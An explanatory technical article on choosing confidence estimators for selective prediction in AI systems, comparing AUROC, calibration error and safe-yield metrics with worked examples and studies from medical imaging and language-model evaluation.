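# Choosing confidence estimators for deployed AI systems when ranking metrics and safe-yield metrics disagree

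## Confidence scores and the decision to accept or defer an answer

In selective prediction, a deployed AI system acts on the answers that are likely to be right and passes the rest to a person. It sorts them using a confidence estimator, a method that gives each answer a score meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. (Some papers use an uncertainty score instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Selective prediction suits work in which a mistake is much worse than the extra effort of a second look. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists finance, healthcare and law as examples. Several estimators are usually available for the same model, and they can disagree about which answers to trust.

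### Thresholds, coverage and safe yield

Take a system that answers 1,000 questions a day, 700 of them correctly, so that its accuracy is 70%. A person has time to check 600 of the answers. The usual way to decide which ones is to set a threshold t: the system accepts an answer whose score is at least t and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of all answers that the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. For some invented scores, the choices might look like this:

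| Threshold t | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 500 | 70 | 50% | 14% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |

Suppose that the people who rely on the system will put up with one error in ten among the answers nobody checks. That limit is the tolerance, τ. The safe yield, written Y@τ, is the largest coverage at which the selective risk measured on the evaluation data stays within it:

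Y@τ = the maximum of coverage(t) over all thresholds t with selective risk(t) ≤ τ

If no threshold lower than 0.85 meets the 10% limit, the safe yield is 40%, which leaves 600 answers, exactly as many as the person can check. At a tolerance of 2%, the safe yield drops to 15%, which leaves 850 answers to check. These figures describe only the evaluation data, and a guarantee about future answers also needs a statistical bound.

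*MedJev* (2026) presents a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) for answering questions about medical images. The model scores every candidate answer, and those scores also serve as a measure of confidence. Its accuracy was 62.33% over all 36,286 test cases and 92.67% on the most confident 14.4%, with the remaining cases going to a clinician. That works out to about 5,200 cases that would skip the clinician, some 380 of them with a wrong answer. A clinic that tolerates errors in 10% of accepted answers could use this threshold, but one that tolerates only 5% would need a stricter one.

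### Where the scores come from

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. The estimators that need the least computation reuse these probabilities. Token likelihood combines the probabilities of the tokens the model produced, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual correction for length, which keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. Token entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible tokens at a step. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and large when the probability is spread over many tokens.

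Self-report methods ask the model to assess its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced one called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model proposes an answer and is then shown that answer and asked whether it is true. The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence score. Performance improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the same question. A simpler method, verbalized confidence, asks the model to state its confidence as a number.

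The reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Cacioli, reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, then compared each estimate with the model's actual success rate over 100 attempts. The estimates from gpt-oss-20b beat random guesses on all seven datasets, but those from Qwen3-8B did worse than random guesses on three.

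Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. If 7 of 10 sampled answers are equivalent, the confidence is 0.7. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy for this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, which is zero when every sample means the same thing. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic word problems and programming tasks. Two agreement-based methods performed best overall, though the results depended on the task and on how the models generated their answers. The drawback of repeated sampling is that ten samples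 take roughly ten times the computation of one answer.

Probes avoid that extra computation. A probe is a small classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, that takes the model's internal activations as input. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, running one took less computation than generating a single token. But a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model through an interface seldom provide. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, restricted their study of medical images to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly to get this access and partly because hospitals often want to run models on their own machines. Most of the evidence on choosing between estimators comes from open-weight models of about 3 to 27 billion parameters, much of it in medical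 imaging, and may not apply to the largest commercial models.

The families are poor substitutes for one another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pooled correlation of 0.086 between verbalized confidence and the signals from sampling and probes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The sampling and probe signals agreed moderately in most settings. Switching estimators can therefore change which answers reach the user, even though the model and its answers stay the same.

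### Two common measures: AUROC and ECE

The most common metric for comparing estimators is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report the AUROC multiplied by 100, so 0.75 appears as 75.

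The AUROC of a confidence estimator measures something different from the AUROC familiar in medicine. For a classifier that detects cancer, the AUROC measures how well its scores rank scans of patients with the disease above scans of patients without it. For a confidence estimator, it measures how well the scores rank the model's correct answers above its wrong ones. The correct answers include both the cancers the model found and the healthy scans it cleared. A scan that the classifier gives a 2% chance of cancer sits near the bottom of the first ranking but may sit near the top of the second, because the model can be highly confident in the answer "no cancer". A paper on a diagnostic model may report a high AUROC of the first kind and give no information about the second.

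A confidence score is calibrated when its numerical value matches the share of answers that are right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores depart from this. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten more have a confidence of 0.6 and six are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.1. The choice of bins is a matter of convention. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, whereas *MedJev* reports an ECE of 6.18% computed with fifteen bins of equal width.

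An estimator can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score from a well-calibrated estimator preserves the ranking, and so the AUROC, but makes the scores too low. Conversely, an estimator that gives every answer from a 70%-accurate model a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero but is useless for sorting, because any threshold accepts all the answers or none. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, which requires right answers to rank ahead of wrong ones.

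### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than practical neural networks. Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read printed characters, which poor printing or noise in the device could corrupt. It treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which each consequence of a decision has a weight and the best rule has the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, it proposed minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a general relation between errors and rejections, and an optimum rule that rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the system should reject every case in which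 its chance of error is above 20%.

Such a rule requires a penalty for each referral, which can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to work directly with error rates and coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for prediction with a reject option and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens. Their theory covers problems without noise, in which a perfect classifier exists. Even for these problems, they proved that with linear classifiers and some data distributions, a learner that must guarantee zero error has to reject everything.

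Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep networks. Their method starts from a network that somebody has already trained and any score that ranks its predictions, and it searches for a threshold that meets a chosen risk limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9% at a coverage of almost 60%. (That is the top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.)

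The same paper also showed early on how much the estimator matters. It compared the network's largest output probability with a variation score, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run several times with some of its units switched off at random. On the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the risk-coverage curves for the two scores nearly coincided. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate of the network's first guess was 10% with the output probability and more than 20% with the variation score.

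### Limiting the risk or fixing the coverage

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) formally defines the two standard targets in selective prediction. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a limit on the selective risk and wants as much coverage as possible. Safe yield measures how well an estimator meets this target. In the bounded-coverage model, the user requires a certain coverage and wants the least risk. This second target suits a team with a fixed amount of time for checking. If the person in the opening example can check only 500 answers, the system has to accept the other 500, and the best estimator is the one that leaves the fewest errors among them. The scores in the table leave 70 errors, a selective risk of 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. The team must then find more time for checking, tolerate more errors or look for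 a better estimator.

Franc and colleagues proved that if one knew the true chance of error for every input, both targets and Chow's cost-based rule would lead to the same kind of policy. The system would accept inputs whose chance of error is below a cut-off, reject those above it, and, where necessary, randomise for those exactly on it. A score that ranked inputs by their true chance of error would therefore suit every user, whatever their error tolerance or workload. Real estimators only approximate this order. One may rank the top fifth of answers well and the rest badly, while another does the reverse. In that case, the better choice depends on how much of the ranking the system will use.

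Khanmohammadi and colleagues found such a case on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. They pooled the answers of five open-weight vision-language models, which were right 61% of the time, and compared seven estimators at a tolerance of 20%. InternalInspector, a probe that combines several kinds of internal activation, had an AUROC of 0.67 and a safe yield of 24%. P(True) had a higher safe yield, 30%, despite a lower AUROC of 0.64. InternalInspector was also the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03. A buyer who relied on the two standard measures, AUROC and ECE, would therefore have chosen InternalInspector over P(True) and sent 60 more answers in every 1,000 to a clinician.

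A third estimator in the study, a probe called BICR, beat both InternalInspector and P(True) on AUROC (0.69) and yield (35%). Its training penalises confidence that persists when the image is blacked out. Anyone who can use BICR on such data does not have to trade one metric against the other, but a hospital that has only InternalInspector and P(True) still has to decide which to deploy. The two metrics can favour different estimators because AUROC counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer, while yield depends on the answers that score highest.

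## Why AUROC can miss differences among the most confident answers

The ROC curve shows how the accepted answers change as the threshold loosens. For each threshold, let u be the share of correct answers that the system accepts and v the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The curve plots u on the vertical axis against v on the horizontal axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the system accepts nothing, moves up with each correct answer accepted and right with each wrong one, and ends at (1, 1), where the system accepts everything. Random scores give a diagonal line on average, while a perfect ranking runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. The AUROC is the area under the whole curve, but the most confident answers determine only the part of the curve near (0, 0).

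### A tolerance as a line on the ROC plot

If the model's accuracy is a, the accepted correct answers make up au of all answers and the accepted wrong ones make up (1 − a)v. Therefore:

coverage = au + (1 − a)v

selective risk = (1 − a)v / ((1 − a)v + au)

A tolerance τ requires the selective risk to be at most τ. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms in v gives (1 − a)(1 − τ)v ≤ aτu, which rearranges to:

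u/v ≥ (1 − a)(1 − τ) / (aτ)

For a given accuracy and tolerance, the right-hand side is the fixed slope of a ray from the origin of the ROC plot. A point meets the tolerance if and only if it lies on or above this ray. The safe yield is the largest coverage among the points on the ROC curve that meet the tolerance.

For the system with 700 correct answers out of 1,000, the threshold of 0.85 accepted 360 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so u is 360/700, or 0.51, and v is 40/300, or 0.13. The ratio u/v is 3.86, exactly the slope required at a 10% tolerance, so the point lies on the ray. The looser threshold of 0.75 has a ratio of 2.63, so its point falls below the ray.

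*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) derives the same line for hospital alarms. Its constraint is a minimum precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and it corresponds to one minus the selective risk. The paper notes that the line rules out a large part of the ROC plot when genuine cases are rare or the required precision is high.

The point where the ray meets the top edge of the plot also corresponds to the best yield any estimator could reach. A perfect ranking reaches it by accepting all the correct answers first, then adding wrong ones until they make up a share τ of the total. This yield is a/(1 − τ), capped at 1. In the SLAKE comparison, it would be 0.61/0.8, or about 76%, while the best estimator reached 35%.

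### Two estimators with opposite strengths

Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the tolerance is 20%. The accuracy is 50%, so the ray has a slope of 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4. Two estimators rank the 200 answers differently:

- Estimator A puts 40 correct answers at the top and mixes the other 60 evenly with all 100 wrong ones.
- Estimator B mixes all 100 correct answers evenly with 40 wrong ones and puts the other 60 wrong ones at the bottom.

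"Evenly" here means that the proportions are the same wherever a threshold cuts the mixed part, ignoring rounding to whole answers.

The curve for A rises along the left edge from (0, 0) to (0, 0.4), then runs straight to (1, 1), so the area under it is 0.70. It meets the ray at u = 0.47 and v = 0.12, where the system accepts about 47 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The safe yield is 29.4%, compared with 62.5% for a perfect ranking.

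The curve for B rises straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1), then runs flat to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.80, but the slope of the first part is only 2.5, so the whole curve after the origin lies below the ray. Even with the strictest threshold, 40 of every 140 accepted answers are wrong, a selective risk of 28.6%, so the safe yield is zero.

This happens because the curves gain their area in different places. The ray reaches the top of the plot at v = 0.25, so no threshold that accepts more than a quarter of the wrong answers can meet the tolerance.

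| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Area where v is below 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| Area where v is above 0.25 | 0.581 | 0.722 |
| AUROC (total area) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Safe yield at τ = 20% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Safe yield at τ = 30% | 38.5% | 71.4% |

B's advantage in AUROC comes entirely from the right-hand part of the plot. B is very good at identifying 60 answers that are certainly wrong, which does not help a user who would never accept enough answers to reach them. At a tolerance of 30%, this ability makes B much the better choice, with a yield of 71.4%, as high as a perfect ranking could achieve.

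*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) expresses the AUROC as one half plus the average of u − v, with equal weight on every coverage from 0 to 100%. The gap between u and v when accepting the top 10% of answers therefore counts as much as the gap when accepting the top 90%, even if the user's tolerance rules out accepting 90%. For A, the gap grows to 0.4 at 20% coverage and then shrinks steadily to zero, so its average is 0.2. For B, it grows to 0.6 at 70% coverage, and its average is 0.3.

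### How steep the curve has to be

The ray gets steeper as the model becomes less accurate or the tolerance becomes stricter. The table also gives the yield of a perfect ranking and the AUROC an estimator needs to guarantee a nonzero yield.

| Accuracy | Tolerance | Slope of the ray | Yield of a perfect ranking | AUROC that rules out zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.25 | 88.9% | 0.78 |
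| 80% | 5% | 4.75 | 84.2% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 20% | 4 | 62.5% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 5% | 19 | 52.6% | 0.97 |
| 40% | 20% | 6 | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 5% | 28.5 | 42.1% | 0.98 |

If the yield is zero, the whole curve lies below the ray, so the AUROC is smaller than the area below the ray. For a slope s of at least 1, that area is 1 − 1/(2s), which gives the last column. With an accuracy of 40% and a tolerance of 5%, an estimator can have an AUROC of almost 0.98 and still be unable to accept any batch of answers safely. An AUROC of 0.80, which is good by the standards of published comparisons, does not guarantee a nonzero yield in five of the six rows.

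A slope of 28.5 means that the share of correct answers the threshold accepts must be at least 28.5 times the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts half of the correct answers, it can accept at most 1.75% of the wrong ones, and a few confident mistakes are enough to exceed that limit.

Tied scores are a common source of such mistakes. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied this problem in semantic entropy by running Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Many answers, some correct and some wrong, scored zero because their samples all agreed. An ordinary threshold has to accept all of these answers or none, so the ROC curve starts with one straight segment, as B's does, and no threshold on these scores can make that segment steeper. The AUROC was still 0.844. A probe trained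 to predict correctness gave the tied answers different scores, often marking the wrong ones as riskier.

The same study found a "risk floor" for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, no threshold that kept a useful level of coverage brought the error rate below 15%. Adding the probe's score lowered the floor. The study tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions, so the size of the problem may differ for other models and tasks. But any score that gives many answers the same top value has the same weakness.

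Training can produce such scores too. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compared nine ways of training models that state their confidence as a number. On mathematics tests, seven of the nine had a safe yield of zero at a 5% tolerance, although the models answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly. Many existing training methods reward a confidence of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that this pushes scores to the extremes, where they no longer show which of two confident answers is safer. Their own method rewards varied scores as well as answers that fall on the correct side of a threshold computed from many questions. It reached a yield of 42.4%.

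### When AUROC settles the choice

If one estimator's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, the choice is simple, because that estimator has at least as large an AUROC and at least as large a safe yield at every tolerance. For the yield, take the point where the lower curve attains its safe yield. At the same v, u is at least as large on the higher curve, so the estimator with that curve accepts the same number of wrong answers and at least as many correct ones. Its coverage is therefore no lower and its selective risk is no higher.

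This argument assumes that a system can operate at any point on the curve. Where scores are tied, the curve has a straight segment, and a system can reach the points between its ends only by accepting some of the tied answers at random. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) describes this as flipping a weighted coin to choose between the two ends. It also proves that one curve lies on or above another in the ROC plot exactly when it does so in the precision-recall plot, which shows the share of accepted answers that are correct against u. So when one of two estimators is better throughout, changing the plot cannot create or remove a conflict between them.

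A reversal is possible only when the curves cross. The curves for A and B cross at v = 0.21 and u = 0.53, on a ray with a slope of 2.5, which corresponds to a tolerance of 28.6%. A has the higher yield below that tolerance and B does between there and 50%, where both can accept everything.

Davis and Goadrich give a more extreme example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but its area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.038. The ranking with the lower AUROC places more than half of the positive cases near the top. Getting the same number of positive cases from the other ranking means accepting many negative ones.

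A model with a higher AUROC can do worse on its highest-ranked cases, even when there are only ten cases in total. In an example from Baranovski, two models rank ten loan applicants, of whom five will repay (R) and five will default (D). From the highest score to the lowest, the first model's order is RDRRRDRDDD and the second's is RRRDDDRDRD. The first has an AUROC of 0.80 and the second 0.72. A lender with money for three loans should use the second model, because its top three applicants all repay, while the first model's top three include one who defaults. The second model is also better if the lender can approve any number of applicants as long as no more than 10% of them default. The lender can then approve three applicants with the second model but only one with the first. If the limit is 20%, the first model is better, because the lender can approve five applicants with it and still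 only three with the second.

Curves can cross without causing a reversal at the tolerance that matters. No point with v above aτ / ((1 − a)(1 − τ)) can meet the tolerance, so the curves to the right of that value do not affect the yield. If one curve is higher everywhere to the left of it, its estimator has at least as large a yield as the other. With an accuracy of 50% and a tolerance of 20%, the comparison needs only the first quarter of the horizontal axis.

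### AUROC on a mixture of tasks

Deployed systems usually handle several kinds of question. AUROC is computed from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and in a mixture many of these pairs combine answers to different kinds of question. The AUROC on the mixture is therefore not the average of the AUROCs on each kind, although accuracy does average this way because each answer is scored on its own.

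Suppose two tasks are the same size, each with 50% accuracy. On the first, every correct answer scores 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. On the second, correct answers score 0.5 and wrong ones 0.4. The AUROC is 1 on each task but 0.75 on the mixture, because the correct answers from the second task rank below the wrong answers from the first. One threshold for the whole mixture can accept only a quarter of the answers without error, while separate thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5 would accept half.

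*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score of this kind for any number of groups. With K groups of equal size, the score's AUROC is 1 within every group but ½ + 1/(2K) overall, so with ten groups the overall AUROC is only 0.55.

The general formula separates the two kinds of pair. In the version given by *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), it is:

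pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

The weight w is the share of all correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same task. If K tasks all have the same number of correct answers and the same number of wrong answers, w is 1/K. The more tasks there are, the more the pooled AUROC depends on whether the scores separate easy tasks from hard ones.

A pooled AUROC can depend almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined scores for several sampled solutions to each reasoning question. About 99% of the correct–wrong pairs compared solutions to different questions. One score had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs, 0.583 on pairs from the same question, and 0.799 on all pairs together. The score was therefore useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but of little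 use for choosing the best of several solutions to one question.

Mixing tasks can also make a score look better or worse than it does on either task. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested estimators on requests that a language model answers by calling a piece of software. Average token likelihood had an AUROC of 0.74 on each of two types of request but 0.71 on the two combined. Answer length, a naive baseline, had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55 on the two types and 0.64 on the two combined. These figures are averages over eight models, and the standard error for a single model was typically 0.04 to 0.08, so the changes illustrate the effect but are not firm estimates.

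Researchers disagree about whether to report AUROC averaged over separate datasets or pooled across them. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) prefers the average, because pooled AUROC rewards a score for ranking easy datasets above hard ones. Ye and colleagues prefer the pooled figure, because setting a different threshold for every type of request is generally impractical. If one threshold serves all the tasks, telling easy tasks from hard ones is an advantage that the pooled figure should include, but if each task has its own threshold, only the ranking within tasks matters.

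The mix of tasks can also determine which estimator ranks first. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B on four sets of questions, scored by 35 uncertainty methods. On the half of the data kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on every task in 239 pairs. In 66 of these pairs, some mixture of the tasks reversed the order.

Other results limit how much we can conclude from these reversals. They disappeared when the researchers rescaled each method's scores to have nearly the same distribution on every task. They also depended on how the researchers judged correctness. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of marking the answers. In a separate test with an image classifier, every estimator that won on all four families of image damage also won on every mixture of them.

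### The case for AUROC

AUROC does not require an error tolerance. A developer who publishes a model may not know who will use it or how many errors they will accept, and a comparison at one tolerance can mislead users who have a different one. In the example above, choosing A for its yield at a 20% tolerance would give a user with a 30% tolerance a yield of 38.5% instead of 71.4%. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, states one of its claims in terms of AUROC because the AUROC and the result at one operating point favoured different scores.

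The AUROC also uses all the labels. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, it compares 10,000 pairs, while A's yield at a 20% tolerance depends on roughly the first 59 answers. If one wrong answer moves from the mixed part of A's ranking to the top, the AUROC falls by at most 0.01, because that answer belongs to only 100 of the pairs. The yield at a 2% tolerance drops from about 20% to zero, because one error among the first 41 answers exceeds the limit. The AUROC therefore usually varies less from one sample to the next, which makes it more useful for detecting a general difference between estimators when labels are scarce.

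The AUROC also has the advantage of not depending on the share of correct answers, provided that the score distributions for correct and wrong answers each stay the same. Both u and v are shares within their own group, so adding more correct answers of the same kind changes neither. The yield, however, can change greatly. If the accuracy in the example rises from 50% to 80% and the tolerance tightens to 10%, the AUROCs of A and B remain 0.70 and 0.80, but their yields become 48.5% and 88.9%.

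This makes AUROC useful for tracking an estimator over time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tests Android malware classifiers over a 30-month period in which both the apps and the error rates changed. It uses AUROC to check whether the confidence ranking was deteriorating, separately from the classifier's accuracy. Its main reliability measure gives more weight to high-confidence errors, because estimators with equal AUROCs can assign high confidence to different numbers of errors.

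Researchers have long disputed whether AUROC treats all estimators alike. As Baranovski recounts, David Hand argued in 2009 that it does not when interpreted as an average over users with different costs of error. The weight given to each cost then depends on the estimator's scores, so the AUROCs of two estimators are averages over different sets of users. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the problem disappears if the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer instead of the best threshold for each cost. Baranovski accepts both points, holding that AUROC treats estimators equally as a measure of ranking but not as an average over costs.

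Ye and colleagues consider AUROC the most appropriate metric for selective prediction because it measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. They found that one version of semantic entropy did better than token likelihood when the system rejected 30% of requests, even though its AUROC was lower (0.74 against 0.76).

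## Metrics taken at an operating point: safe yield and its relatives

An operating point is the coverage and selective risk that a system has at one threshold. Metrics taken at an operating point exclude the part of the ranking that the system would never use. Most research on uncertainty in language models does not report these metrics. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers, 146 of which tested whether a score predicts correctness. Of those, 81 reported only ranking metrics such as AUROC.

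### Computing the safe yield

The calculation needs a list of answers, each with a score and a label of right or wrong:

1. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
2. At each distinct score, count all the answers with that score or a higher one, and the wrong answers among them. The second count divided by the first is the running error rate.
3. Find the lowest score at which the running error rate is at most τ. The safe yield is the share of answers with that score or a higher one. If no score qualifies, the yield is zero.

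Here is an invented example with twelve answers, five of which have the same score of 0.80:

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Running error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.93 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.91 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.60 | 12 | 4 | 33% |

At a tolerance of 20%, the lowest threshold that qualifies is 0.88, so the safe yield is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

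The running error rate rises with each wrong answer and falls with each correct one, so it can exceed the tolerance and later come back within it. A program that stopped at the first violation would accept only the answer at 0.98 and report a yield of 8%.

A program that ignored ties could make the opposite mistake. Four of the five answers at 0.80 are correct. If the sort happens to list those four first, the program finds 2 errors among the first 10 answers and reports a yield of 83%. No threshold can achieve that yield, because a threshold of 0.80 also accepts the fifth answer, which is wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore accept all tied answers together and never use the correct labels to break a tie.

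A few confident errors can reduce the safe yield to zero, even if the estimator ranks the remaining answers well. To stay within an error tolerance τ, the system must accept at least (1 − τ)/τ correct answers for every wrong one. That is 4 correct answers at a tolerance of 20%, 9 at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. If the three highest scores belong to wrong answers and the tolerance is 5%, no threshold qualifies until the system also accepts 57 correct answers, and each further error adds 19 to that number.

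A nonzero yield can also come from a single answer that happened to be correct. If the answer with the highest confidence is correct and has no ties, the yield is above zero at every tolerance, including zero. On a test of 1,000 mathematics problems, Rodriguez and Rohrbach report yields of 0.1%, or one problem, for some models at a 5% tolerance. To exclude such cases, Khanmohammadi and colleagues considered only thresholds that accepted at least 30 answers.

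This minimum has a larger effect on smaller test sets. With 100 answers, it turns every yield below 30% into zero, but with 10,000 it affects only yields below 0.3%. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues split one medical benchmark into 19 hospital departments, two departments never reached the minimum and so had a yield of zero. A paper should state the minimum it uses so that readers can tell whether a zero means that no answers were safe to accept or that there were too few to meet the minimum.

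### Related metrics

Several other metrics describe one operating point or a small part of the ranking. They differ in what the evaluator fixes and what the data then determine.

| Metric | Fixed in advance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Safe yield, or coverage at a required accuracy | Error rate among accepted answers | Share of answers accepted |
| Risk at fixed coverage | Share of answers accepted | Error rate among them |
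| Error in the top tenth | Share accepted, at 10% | Error rate among them |
| Correct answers accepted at a low rate of accepted errors | Share of wrong answers accepted (v) | Share of correct answers accepted (u) |
| Partial AUROC | A range of v, starting from 0 | Area under the ROC curve in that range |
| Share of errors above 0.8 | The score 0.8 | Share of wrong answers scoring higher |

The share of errors above 0.8 depends on the numerical scale of the scores. All the other metrics depend only on their order.

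**Coverage at a required accuracy** is another name for the safe yield. For example, coverage at 95% accuracy is the safe yield at a 5% tolerance. But *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports a similarly named metric, "coverage at target risk", for a threshold chosen with a statistical guarantee. That metric is a certified yield, which is usually lower than the safe yield on the same data.

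Safe yield measures how much work the system can take over, but it depends on both the quality of the estimator and the accuracy of the model. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compares 12 estimators on 12 open-weight vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Average AUROC varied more between estimators (0.59 to 0.74) than between models (0.67 to 0.75), but the choice of model mattered more for yield at a 20% tolerance, which ranged from 17% to 46% between estimators and from 20% to 61% between models. A comparison of estimators by yield should therefore use the same answers from the same model.

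Dividing the yield by that of a perfect ranking removes part of the effect of accuracy. Seifi and colleagues found that the best estimators reached between 52% and 76% of the perfect ranking's yield, depending on answer length. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that BICR reached 45% of it on SLAKE but only 8% on GMAI-MMBench, a broader collection of medical images.

**Risk at fixed coverage** suits a team that can check a fixed share of the answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports it at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, uses 80% and 90%. These figures do not show whether a smaller share of the answers would meet a strict error tolerance. An estimator with a 12% error rate at 80% coverage might have a rate of 1% or 10% at 30% coverage.

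The result also depends on whether the model gives enough correct answers to fill the required coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* states that if a share p of all answers is correct and the system accepts a share c, the accuracy of the accepted answers is at most p/c (or 1, if that is lower). Eight small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare disease cases. If the system had to accept answers for 10% of those cases, at most 46% of the accepted answers would be correct, even with a perfect ranking.

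**Error in the top tenth** is the risk at 10% coverage. It is useful for comparing estimators when all their yields are zero. On GMAI-MMBench at a 20% tolerance, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a yield of zero for both P(True) and a probe called CCPS. P(True) was much closer to being usable, with an error of 29% in its top tenth compared with 59% for CCPS.

The error rate in the top tenth of answers may not reflect differences within that tenth or below it. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR had 25% errors in its top tenth, which exceeds the tolerance, but its yield was 4.5% because a smaller group of answers at the top was safe. On SLAKE, P(True) and InternalInspector had almost the same error rate in the top tenth (10.0% and 10.5%), but P(True) had the higher yield because the two differed further down the ranking.

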